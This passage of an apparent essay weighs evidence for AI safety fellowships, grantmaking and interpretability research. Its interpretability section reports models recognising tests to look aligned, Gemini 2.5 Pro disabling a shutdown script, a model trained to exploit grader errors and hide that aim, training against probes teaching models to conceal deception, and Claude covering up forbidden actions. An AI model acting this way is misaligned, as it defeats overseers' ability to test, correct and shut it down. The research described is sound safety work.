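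The researcher treated these numbers with caution because the original ratings were guesses made years later. Hindsight may well have biased these guesses towards the current ratings, which would make the first impressions even less reliable than they look. But some people will have improved or lost interest since, and that doesn't make the first rating wrong. Most of the ratings also came from brief contact, while a fellowship has application forms, tests and references.

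Even with all that information, prediction is weak. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares applicants' submissions with their mentors' ratings during the programme. The application data accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34 per cent in the next and 26 per cent in a third. In three cohorts, people who did well on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but mentors did not rate them any higher afterwards. These figures cover only admitted applicants, and as with the accepted NeurIPS papers, the narrow range of people compared probably hides part of the link between application data and ratings. The analysis concludes that selectors can recognise the weakest applicants, but that fine ranking near the top is "largely guesswork".

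That supports Thomas-Walters's assumption about people close to the cutoff, and gives some support to a lottery. A commenter with experience in global health proposed that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round, then follow both those accepted and those rejected for several years. Others thought it unfair to turn away a top applicant by chance. But if nobody can reliably rank the best applicants, a lottery among them is not much more arbitrary than the present system.

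### When most of the value comes from a few people

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, a bootcamp organiser, raised a different objection. The commenter expected the best three participants in a typical group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. The bootcamp existed mainly for those three, and it admitted the others because nobody could be certain who the three would be. A study of people near the cutoff would compare the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth and miss the people who mattered most. The commenter could not remember anyone who was admitted in the bottom tenth and turned out to be in the top tenth. That conflicts with the senior researcher's experience, although each account rests on one person's memory.

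Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. They may do a great deal of good, but little of it is due to the programme, which may have its largest effect on people near the cutoff.

The reply is inconclusive, because a small effect on an exceptional person can outweigh a large effect on a typical one. Suppose one participant does 50 times as much good per year as a typical researcher. If the fellowship gets this person started just three months earlier, the gain equals 12.5 years of typical research. If it persuades a typical researcher to spend ten years in a field they would otherwise never have entered, the gain is 10 years. Nobody knows whether the factor of 50 is realistic, but if it is, a programme could be well worth its cost and still have no visible effect at the cutoff.

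Thomas-Walters accepted that the method measures the effect only at the cutoff. It would help a funder decide whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, but is less suited to deciding whether the programme should exist.

### The replies from MATS and ML4Good

Kidd's main answer to the audit was that MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not insist that they would never have got there otherwise. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants. Kidd reasoned that they would presumably have taken a better option if they had one, since MATS offers less pay and prestige than a permanent job at a safety organisation. This suggests that MATS was their best option at the time, but it does not show how much better it was than the alternatives, or how long they would have waited for something else. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a goal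 of speed makes the comparison easier. The date of a person's first job in the field is usually public, so an evaluator could check whether admitted applicants start one sooner than those who narrowly missed a place.

Kidd also opposed choosing fellows at random. Mentors volunteer their time and pick their own fellows, and the best mentors will work only with the best applicants. The most important results, such as new organisations and important papers, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear, and Kidd believes AI may match human abilities in general within a few years. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they do not apply to a study of past applicants, which would not require mentors to accept fellows they didn't choose.

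Kidd also raised the familiar problem that nobody can yet observe the final outcome and proxies may mislead. Researchers still disagree, for instance, about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback has made AI safer or more dangerous, so a programme that trained people to work on it might have done good or harm. Kidd is right that no study of careers can resolve this. But the programmes already advertise careers and publications as evidence of success, and a comparison group would at least show how much of that success the programmes caused.

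ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps and was not among the 17, responded by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment gives the survey's response rate, an estimate for people who did not answer, the full cost per outcome and the main caveats. It chose its outcome measures before the survey, but not before the bootcamps. It had no comparison group either, but said it would try to include one for its next cohort.

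Coefficient Giving may have better evidence about MATS than the public does. According to Kidd, it has carried out several detailed investigations of the fellowship's impact but has never published them. Kidd suggested that these might be better than an independent study, because Coefficient Giving employs many of the few people who understand both AI safety strategy and grant evaluation. Critics replied that finding the best available grant is a different task from measuring what a programme caused, and that outsiders cannot check an unpublished analysis. Kidd then agreed that an independent study by a capable team would be preferable, but doubted that anyone could easily hire such a team. Other donors can currently see that Coefficient Giving has funded a programme, but not how strong its evidence was.

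## Funding as a sign of good research

Coefficient Giving has renewed its funding for MATS and increased it over time. Many people treat this as a sign of quality, with some reason, since a renewal means that somebody who knew the project and could ask hard questions chose to fund it again. Follow-on funding is also easy to add up, which is why Halcyon Futures advertises its $500 million. Such a total is only as informative about the research as the way grantmakers reach their decisions allows.

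### How grantmakers decide

Julian Hazell, who made AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers brings the total to 70 to 90. These people directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Dividing Manifund's totals for the main funders by 30 to 60 gives roughly $10 million to $19 million per grantmaker in 2025, and $31 million to $62 million in 2026 if the number of grantmakers has not grown.

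In the simplest case, an applicant sends a proposal, and a grantmaker reads it, investigates, and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. The grantmaker can also change the proposal, for example by asking for a bigger budget for one part of the work, suggesting a new hire, or making the second half of the money depend on milestones. Other grants begin with the grantmaker, who writes a plan for an organisation that does not exist yet and looks for someone to found it. Jake Mendel, who funds technical research at Coefficient Giving, spends most of the time trying to get better proposals written, and objects in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* to the idea that the job is sorting a big pile of them.

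By the time a project comes up for renewal, its grantmaker may have recruited the founder, shaped the budget and advised on strategy. The grantmaker then knows the project better than anyone else outside it, but is also partly judging their own work. At Coefficient Giving, only one person besides the main investigator now has to actively approve a typical grant, and investigations are shorter than they used to be.

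A rejection is even harder to interpret. Hazell regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals turned down or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Donors may also firmly prefer not to fund projects that their grantmakers would like to support.

The size of a grant depends heavily on how much the funder has to spend. With Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments almost tripling in 2026, an organisation whose grant only doubled would have a smaller share of the total than before. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers are also encouraging its strongest grantees to make bigger plans. It gives as examples two recent staff recommendations, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Epoch's grant is more than double what it received in the previous four years. Coefficient Giving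 also wants grantees to consider spending more on computing power and on salaries that can compete for top talent, so some of the extra money may pay for the same amount of work at a higher price.

### MATS and Resolution

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, uses MATS as an example of a small early grant that succeeded. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to the project that became MATS, which some students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative were running on the side. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year with around 100 fellows each.

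The early grant probably made a difference, since a student project with no record had few other sources of money. The size of today's cohorts adds little evidence beyond the follow-on funding itself, as MATS can train 100 people at once because donors pay for 100 places. Alumni careers are better evidence, despite the selection problem, because employers make their own hiring decisions.

Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads, began with far more money. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The announcement mentions no condition about research results. Coefficient Giving, the only funder for now, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Research results are supposed to matter later, as Resolution hopes to demonstrate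 some success and then raise larger sums from several sources.

There are good reasons not to tie the money to results. Resolution wants either to make progress towards more reliable alignment or to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard. A milestone covering both would be difficult to write, and one that rewarded only progress would give staff a reason to report progress. It is also uncertain whether Resolution can hire enough strong researchers, and a funder can check that within a year. But if Coefficient Giving pays out the $52 million, outsiders will learn that Resolution found staff and needed computers, and they shouldn't count the payment as a second favourable judgement of the research.

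The grantmakers did have the founders' past work to judge by. Jesse Hoogland, one of the cofounders, previously ran a research organisation called Timaeus. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* names Hoogland among the founders whom Manifund funded early and would now like as regrantors, who distribute a budget that a funder gives them.

### What a second funder adds

When three funders support a project, how much the second and third add to the evidence that it is good depends on whether they judged it independently. If half of all projects are good, and a funder renews 80 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the rest, one renewal raises the chance that a project is good from 50 to 67 per cent. Further renewals raise that chance only if they are independent.

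| Funders that renewed | Chance the project is good, if each funder judged independently | Chance if the others copied the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 67% |

AI safety funders are only partly independent of one another. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal, Coefficient Giving expects to move about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main partner, Good Ventures, and more from "dozens of other AI safety funders" that it advises. A project could therefore list several donors who all followed advice from the same team. Funders can also share a grantmaker. Aidan O'Gara makes grants at Longview Philanthropy and has a regranting budget from Manifund, although Manifund mostly avoids inviting existing grantmakers.

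Small grants can also lead directly to large ones. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* reports that the 2024 edition of the *Shallow Review* survey started with $8,000 from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's regranting budget. Austin Chen of Manifund then mentioned the survey in a forum post, which led Coefficient Giving to pay for the rest. Three regrantors also published their reasons for supporting Timaeus, which helped when it applied to larger funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

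This can be a sensible division of labour, in which a small funder takes a chance early and a larger one benefits from what the small one learned. The larger funder's grant adds evidence if it checks the reasons and finds them sound, but very little if it is reassured mainly because somebody respected has already paid. Readers can't tell which happened from the published amounts.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a critique from outside the field, argues that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. This is an objection to who benefits and does not show that the research is bad. But funders and grantees with the same background may share blind spots, which would make even their honest, separate judgements less independent than they look.

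### Success stories and reviews of whole portfolios

Funders prefer to talk about grants that went well. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites "the compounding value of early bets" as a lesson from a decade of grantmaking. Hazell says that AI safety grantmakers have a strong record and gives a few examples, but adds that many of the most impressive are too sensitive to describe. Hazell jokingly asks readers to take this on trust, and advises anyone considering a career in grantmaking to ask grantmakers privately.

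*Regranting in 2026*, a collection of Manifund's successes, lists Rob Long, who received five weeks' pay to study whether AI systems could be conscious. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from Macroscopic, Longview and others. Eleos also carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a leading AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The commission is better evidence of good research than the $2 million, because it shows that somebody wanted the work itself.

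Even a real success reveals little about how well a funder chooses grants. If a fund makes 40 speculative grants of $250,000 and one grows into another MATS, the fund may consider the $10 million well spent. But it could point to the same success whether the other 39 grants had failed or half of them had also done well. A donor who wants to know whether this fund picks better than a rival needs to see the results of all 40.

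Nuño Sempere used public information to find out what became of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees from 2018 and 2019. Starting from the full list helps a reviewer avoid picking only the successes. It also brings in failures that funders rarely mention when they describe their records, such as the 2018 grants that participants in Sempere's later experiment considered almost worthless. However, an outside reviewer can miss private work, and Sempere found too little information to judge some grants.

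Reviews of this kind are still uncommon. In 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its charitable arm, the Future Fund, gave many people regranting budgets. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, was still asking LessWrong readers which grants had been the most harmful. Much of the field's spending is also too recent for a useful review. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 at less than $5 billion, and the main funders' expected total for 2026 alone is more than a third of that.

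### Combining several evaluators

Most funders try to reach one decision on each proposal, which can hide disagreement among their staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a method called the S-process to preserve that disagreement. Each evaluator estimates how much good the first dollars given to each applicant would do and how quickly the benefit of further dollars would fall. The donors decide how much to rely on each evaluator. Software then simulates the resulting grants, the evaluators discuss them and revise their estimates, and the donors make the final decisions.

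This produces different grants than averaging the evaluators' scores would. If one evaluator rates an unusual theory project 10, another rates it 0, and both rate a conventional project 6, the conventional project has the higher average, 6 to 5. In the S-process, the first evaluator can still direct part of their share of the money to the theory project. An unusual idea needs only one strong supporter, so a grant from this fund does not mean that the evaluators agreed. Tallinn has said that the evaluators' debates keep returning to the more basic question of whether a given project would do good or harm.

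Lightcone Commons, a platform from the organisation that runs LessWrong, grew out of work on this process and has decided its first round of grants. Donors can rely on its evaluators, share the cost of a project with other donors, and join without committing money in advance. It promises evaluators "with strong track records", but without more reviews of past grants it is hard to know which evaluators have them.

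### Mainstream experience and written criteria

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an AI policy advocacy group in Washington, blames some of these problems on inexperience. In 2025 Green-Lowe looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff of five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. The closest match had spent a decade as a charity's chief development officer, a job that usually involves raising money rather than giving it away. Green-Lowe also counted four people with research backgrounds on these teams for every political advocate, and suspected that this led the funders to favour research over advocacy.

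Green-Lowe had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, using written scoring rules. For example, a rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the number of apartments it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the final scores. Green-Lowe wanted AI safety funders to do something similar, but to let grantmakers overrule the points if they explained why in writing. By contrast, Green-Lowe's own group never learned how many meetings with officials or press mentions its donors expected for their money.

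Before publishing, Green-Lowe sent the criticism to the five funders. Some people corrected details, but Green-Lowe says none changed the main point, that funders apply no formal criteria to most AI governance grants. Traditional foundations may not have solved the problem either. In *The Unfinished Work of Choosing Well*, an article in a mainstream philanthropy journal, Brown argues that foundations have become better at learning but still pay too little attention to how they make judgements.

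Points would also be less informative in AI safety than in homelessness, because AI safety has nothing comparable to a count of apartments. A scoring sheet would mostly contain proxies, and applicants would learn to optimise for them. The stronger part of the proposal is to write the reasons down. If a grantmaker recorded in 2026 what a project should achieve by 2028, somebody could check then, and a renewal would be easier to interpret. Coefficient Giving's investigators write up their reasons, but mainly for colleagues. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, one of its senior grantmakers, complained of growing misconceptions about what the organisation funds and why. Publishing more of the write-ups might have prevented some of these.

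### Whether funders avoid ambitious research

If funders systematically prefer one kind of research, the money a project attracts partly reflects that preference. In May 2026 Braun argued that jobs and funding in AI safety are biased against ambition, and wished that the typical researcher would take on much harder problems. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed about jobs, because AI companies push their staff to work on whatever is important now, but did not really agree about funding. Shlegeris could not think of any ambitious line of research that deserved stronger encouragement.

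Braun replied that ambitious proposals are very hard to evaluate because they usually lack good short-term milestones. Braun gave Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI as an example of valuable ambitious work. Shlegeris pointed out that Byrnes does have funding. Braun had meant that Byrnes could probably earn at least ten times as much at an AI company, not that such researchers get nothing. This is a much narrower claim, because any nonprofit researcher with the right skills could say something similar, including one who works on modest problems.

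Max Nadeau, who makes technical grants at Coefficient Giving, could quickly recall about $40 million in grants from the past year for mathematical research aimed at stronger safety guarantees. All of it went to people who knew the LessWrong literature well and were trying to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Nadeau noted that this was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends in a year, but did not think it was enough or that it settled the argument.

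This evidence rules out the strongest version of Braun's complaint, that ambitious work gets almost nothing. It cannot show whether ambitious proposals are held to a higher standard. That depends on how many good ambitious proposals funders rejected and how many conventional ones of similar quality they accepted, and nobody in the exchange had those figures. The $40 million is about 11 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and training in 2025. The grant to Resolution, announced about two months later, is four times as large. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September, is a call for founders of "ambitious AI safety initiatives".

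Other participants doubted that incentives were the main obstacle. One thought ambitious proposals were often so hard to follow that only a few dozen people could assess them, and that those people were busy and had strong opinions. Another thought a higher bar was reasonable because ambitious research is harder to do well and the people who propose it tend to have less experience. A third thought ambition often makes research worse by steering people away from interesting questions they do not yet know how to scale up. Participants also used the word "ambitious" differently. Nadeau's total counts mathematical work, while Braun's list of valuable ambitious research also included some interpretability. Braun later added that the original remark was meant to thank people who take risks, and that grantmakers might not be able to fix the problem easily.

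*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* describes a policy of funding technical work only if it is ambitious enough that it might apply to AI far more capable than people. A funder with this policy could reject an excellent control project, so a rejection would reflect the funder's view of the threat rather than the quality of the work.

### Funding that depends on AI companies

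Funding can also change for reasons unrelated to any project. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists questions written for a strategy meeting that October, with comments from about five people. The first is how likely OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading AI companies are to lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude had put the chance at 10 per cent, and said their own guess would be higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, are also heavily exposed to AI. Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled.

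Much of the expected new money is tied to the same companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates, according to TNW, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth each year, that would be $37 billion for all causes. If the $370 billion lost 80 per cent of its value, a tenth would be about $7 billion. Many safety projects could then lose their grants at the same time, including some whose research was going well. While share prices are rising, a mediocre project may get a larger grant more easily than a good one did in 2019.

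## Interpretability: explanation, benchmark scores or practical use

Interpretability researchers publish more papers at the big machine learning conferences than any other safety subfield, but they disagree about what counts as progress. Some want a faithful explanation, an account of a model's inner workings that matches what causes its behaviour. Others compare methods by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A growing number ask whether a method helps with a practical safety task, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Despite this disagreement, rival laboratories can at least discuss what is missing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's unsolved problems and has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

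The choice of standard matters because the same tool can do well on one and badly on another. The clearest example is the sparse autoencoder, which interpretability researchers worked on heavily in 2024.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes a word, each layer of the network produces thousands of numbers, called activations, one for each neuron. Early researchers found that many neurons responded to more than one concept, which made networks harder to interpret. In a well-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts.

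A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It approximates the activations *x* as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each *f* is a number, zero or higher, for how strongly that feature is present. In the simplest version, training minimises this quantity:

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

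The first term penalises an inaccurate sum, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary may have many thousands of entries, but only a few should be active for any one word. Researchers then label a feature, for example as "deception", after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

### Whether the explanation is true

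A label is only a guess about what a feature does. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports a point made at the July 2026 workshop by Atticus Geiger of the interpretability company Goodfire, that labelling a direction "deception" does not show that it does anything in the model. To test a label, researchers change the feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

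Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported in *Circuits Updates*. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model got all of them right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. They traced the fall to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93 per cent. The features came from a crosscoder, a close relative of the SAE.

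The intervention recovered 45 of the 52 lost percentage points, which is strong evidence that the refusal feature matters. It is weaker evidence for the explanation based on attention, because reducing refusal might restore the answers in some other way. Goel and colleagues also tested several rival explanations, but their work explains only one behaviour of one model, and they asked readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

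Daniel Tan, who has worked in the subfield, calls mechanistic interpretability disappointing in an undated essay. He argues that if its methods worked well, researchers would already have mapped many interesting circuits (groups of connected parts that together perform a task) in medium-sized open models. Tan considers the circuit for indirect object identification still the most interesting one found in any language model. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

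Part of the difficulty is conceptual. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026) argued that researchers still lack a clear account of what computation in a network consists of, including where one circuit ends and another begins. Without that, two people could explain the same behaviour with different circuits and have no agreed way to choose between them. Geiger made a deeper criticism of SAEs, whose design treats each concept as a single direction. Geiger said this is false because models store concepts in curved shapes with several dimensions. If so, an SAE might split one concept into many features with separate labels, each partly right.

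### Scores that nobody could interpret

Checking explanations by hand is slow, so researchers have mostly compared SAEs by two numbers: how few features are active and how accurately they reconstruct the activations. One common measure of accuracy is *loss recovered*. Loss is the model's error in predicting the next word. Researchers replace the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much the loss rises, compared with the rise when they set the activations to zero:

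loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 1.5, the loss with the SAE is 2.0 and the loss with the activations set to zero is 11.5. The SAE then recovers 9.5 of the 10 points of loss added by zeroing, or 95 per cent.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that the percentage of loss recovered usually understates how much a sparse autoencoder (SAE) damages a model's predictions. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer tended to make a model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The percentage doesn't reflect this because lowering the loss takes more compute the lower it already is, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which may do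 further damage.

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind was working on SAEs, agreed with much of this but thought it was hard to reliably convert loss into computing power. He added, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality." An SAE that loses much of the model's activity may still be useful if it keeps the part someone needs, and neither number measures whether it does.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, comes closer to testing whether a method finds the real mechanism. The first of its two tracks scores methods on how well the circuit they identify for a task accounts for the model's behaviour. The second tests whether a method can find where the model keeps a particular intermediate value, such as the digit to carry in a sum. Evaluators replace that value with one from a different input and check whether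 the output changes as it should. On this track, SAE features did no better than plain neurons. A supervised method, which uses examples to search for a value that researchers specify in advance, did best.

The low score suggests that SAEs are a poor way to locate known quantities. But their main attraction is that they might find something nobody thought to look for, and the score doesn't rule that out, because a benchmark of this kind has to specify the right answer beforehand.

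Researchers also keep introducing new methods with their own tests. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. On their own evaluations, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. This result helps someone choose among those lenses, but it doesn't show how well a good SAE would have done.

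### Judging methods by the tasks they help with

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers start from a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help the arrival of human-level AI go well, and then choose a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models and that gives a clear result. Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about whether the larger problem had become easier.

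The argument rests largely on the team's own year of work on SAEs. The team improved the standard scores, but after the first six months they felt they had learned little about whether SAEs could explain any activation in interpretable terms. They could not say what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant, or how low it had to be.

Nanda and colleagues learned more by testing a prediction. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary linear probe, which uses the raw activations. In the team's March 2025 results, both kinds of classifier had to recognise harmful requests. Linear probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of request that were absent from the training data, where the SAE classifiers did clearly worse. SAEs also did poorly at making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The team mentions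 one counterexample, a study in which SAEs seemed better for classifiers that detect personal information, but even there the SAE classifiers did worse on English-only data.

SAEs did better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. Researchers used them to find that a model represents which people and things it has facts about, and to help extract a hidden goal. The team did not call SAEs useless, but it concluded that they were not useful enough to justify how much work the subfield was putting into them, so it moved most of its effort elsewhere.

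The main example of useful work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When a team under Jack Lindsey found the activation pattern associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the measured rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda stresses that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods, including sparse autoencoders.

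The 8 per cent figure is itself uncertain. Nanda and colleagues point out that the subtracted pattern might have contained other concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it may have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover. They doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. Even so, Anthropic learned before release that its original result was not trustworthy.

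A less flattering example for interpretability involves Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished solving mathematics problems. Tools that examine a model's internals take substantial resources to use on a model like this, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning, which showed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied.

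They present this as a lesson in trying simple methods first, which is a good lesson. It also shows that a task-based measure can make an interpretability team look productive while making its special techniques look unnecessary. A funder deciding whether to pay for research on model internals has to compare the results people get with internal tools to the results they get by only reading and writing text.

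### Auditing games

An auditing game allows that comparison. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other researchers try to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Of the four teams that investigated, the three with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

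The successful teams had two advantages, and the more important one may have been the training data, which included documents describing the model's odd behaviour. Their success may therefore be weaker evidence for interpretability than it appears. Nanda and colleagues, who admire the study, note that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for suspicious documents. If a model developed a bad goal by accident, its training data would contain no such documents.

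*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool built from two copies of a language model. One copy describes a set of activations in text, the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. On an automated auditing benchmark, AI agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to that model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

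In May 2026 researchers connected with MATS published Diff Mining, which compares a model before and after extra training. It found more than a third of the biases they had planted, without anyone directing it to a particular one. That is useful to an auditor who would otherwise find none, but it is far from enough to show that a model has no hidden flaws.

Critics object that these tools help people without giving them understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to Nanda's team, argues that usefulness and understanding do not coexist as goals in practice. Researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work, compete with easier methods that avoid it, and end up keeping whichever method performs best. On this view, natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may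 include thoughts the model never had.

The worry about invented descriptions is sound. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards faithful descriptions, so they checked their audit findings with independent methods. But the tool's results on the auditing benchmark count against the claim that it also fails as a practical aid. Unreliable descriptions can still help an investigator who has another way to check each one.

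A tool may also become less useful once developers rely on it. At the same workshop in July, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI described experiments in which researchers penalised a model during training whenever a probe detected deception. Raising the penalty mostly taught the model to hide its deception, either by finding justifications for cheating or by shifting the activations that the probe reads. The method can sometimes work, since at some settings the model did honest work that it would not otherwise have done. But a probe's score on a model that wasn't trained against it is a poor guide to its performance on one that was, so an auditing game that leaves out this training will overstate how well the probe works.

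### The case for ambitious work

The objection to judging research by present tasks is that the best discoveries may not help with any of them for years. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had needed to predict how their theories would change the world, and had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. The reader thought a whole generation of AI safety researchers was settling for small improvements that could never solve the underlying problem.

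Others replied that small improvements account for most progress in most fields, and can reduce risk a great deal even if they don't solve any problem completely. Nanda and colleagues accept that the most important insights may come from undirected curiosity, and report that their own team disagrees about how much curiosity-driven work to support. Their claim is only about what an additional researcher should work on. They think interpretability attracts people who enjoy basic science, and so probably has too much of it. They advise researchers who follow their curiosity to set a time limit, often two weeks, and then look for a task that shows whether the insight is real.

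The disagreement depends mainly on how much time researchers have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. There is time for a decade of basic research if that moment is 30 years away, but if it is three years away, most of that research will arrive too late unless AI agents can do it much faster than people. Nanda told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious vision of the subfield was probably dead, and that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

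Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of the early work used the image model InceptionV1, and almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the network's architecture made 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. Cammarata reports that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, and wants researchers to use AI agents to study the neurons directly.

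If Cammarata is right, SAEs were an elaborate solution to a tangle that did not exist, and their failure is only weak evidence about whether ambitious interpretability can work. But the essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and "easy to interpret" is a judgement about labels. Geiger's point applies to neurons as much as to SAE features, because a reader can see what a neuron responds to and still not know what the model uses it for. The natural next test is to predict, from the neurons alone, how a model will behave on untried inputs.

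### Two laboratories change direction

The large companies have recently moved towards practical use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had turned away from its long-running effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic research on how models think and how the effects of training generalise.

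Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency. The first is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. The second is that investigators may learn less from simply reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gemini investigation succeeded because the model's confusion was visible in its written reasoning. As models write out less of their reasoning, simple methods may lose comparisons they won in 2025.

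Two leading teams have now moved in the same direction, but not independently. Lindsey commented on a draft of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and its authors studied the work of Lindsey's team as a model. The teams also differ on method. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not much help during the research, which mostly consists of trying things until the behaviour makes sense. A funder who insisted on a proxy task from the start might therefore have rejected some of the work that Nanda's team admires most.

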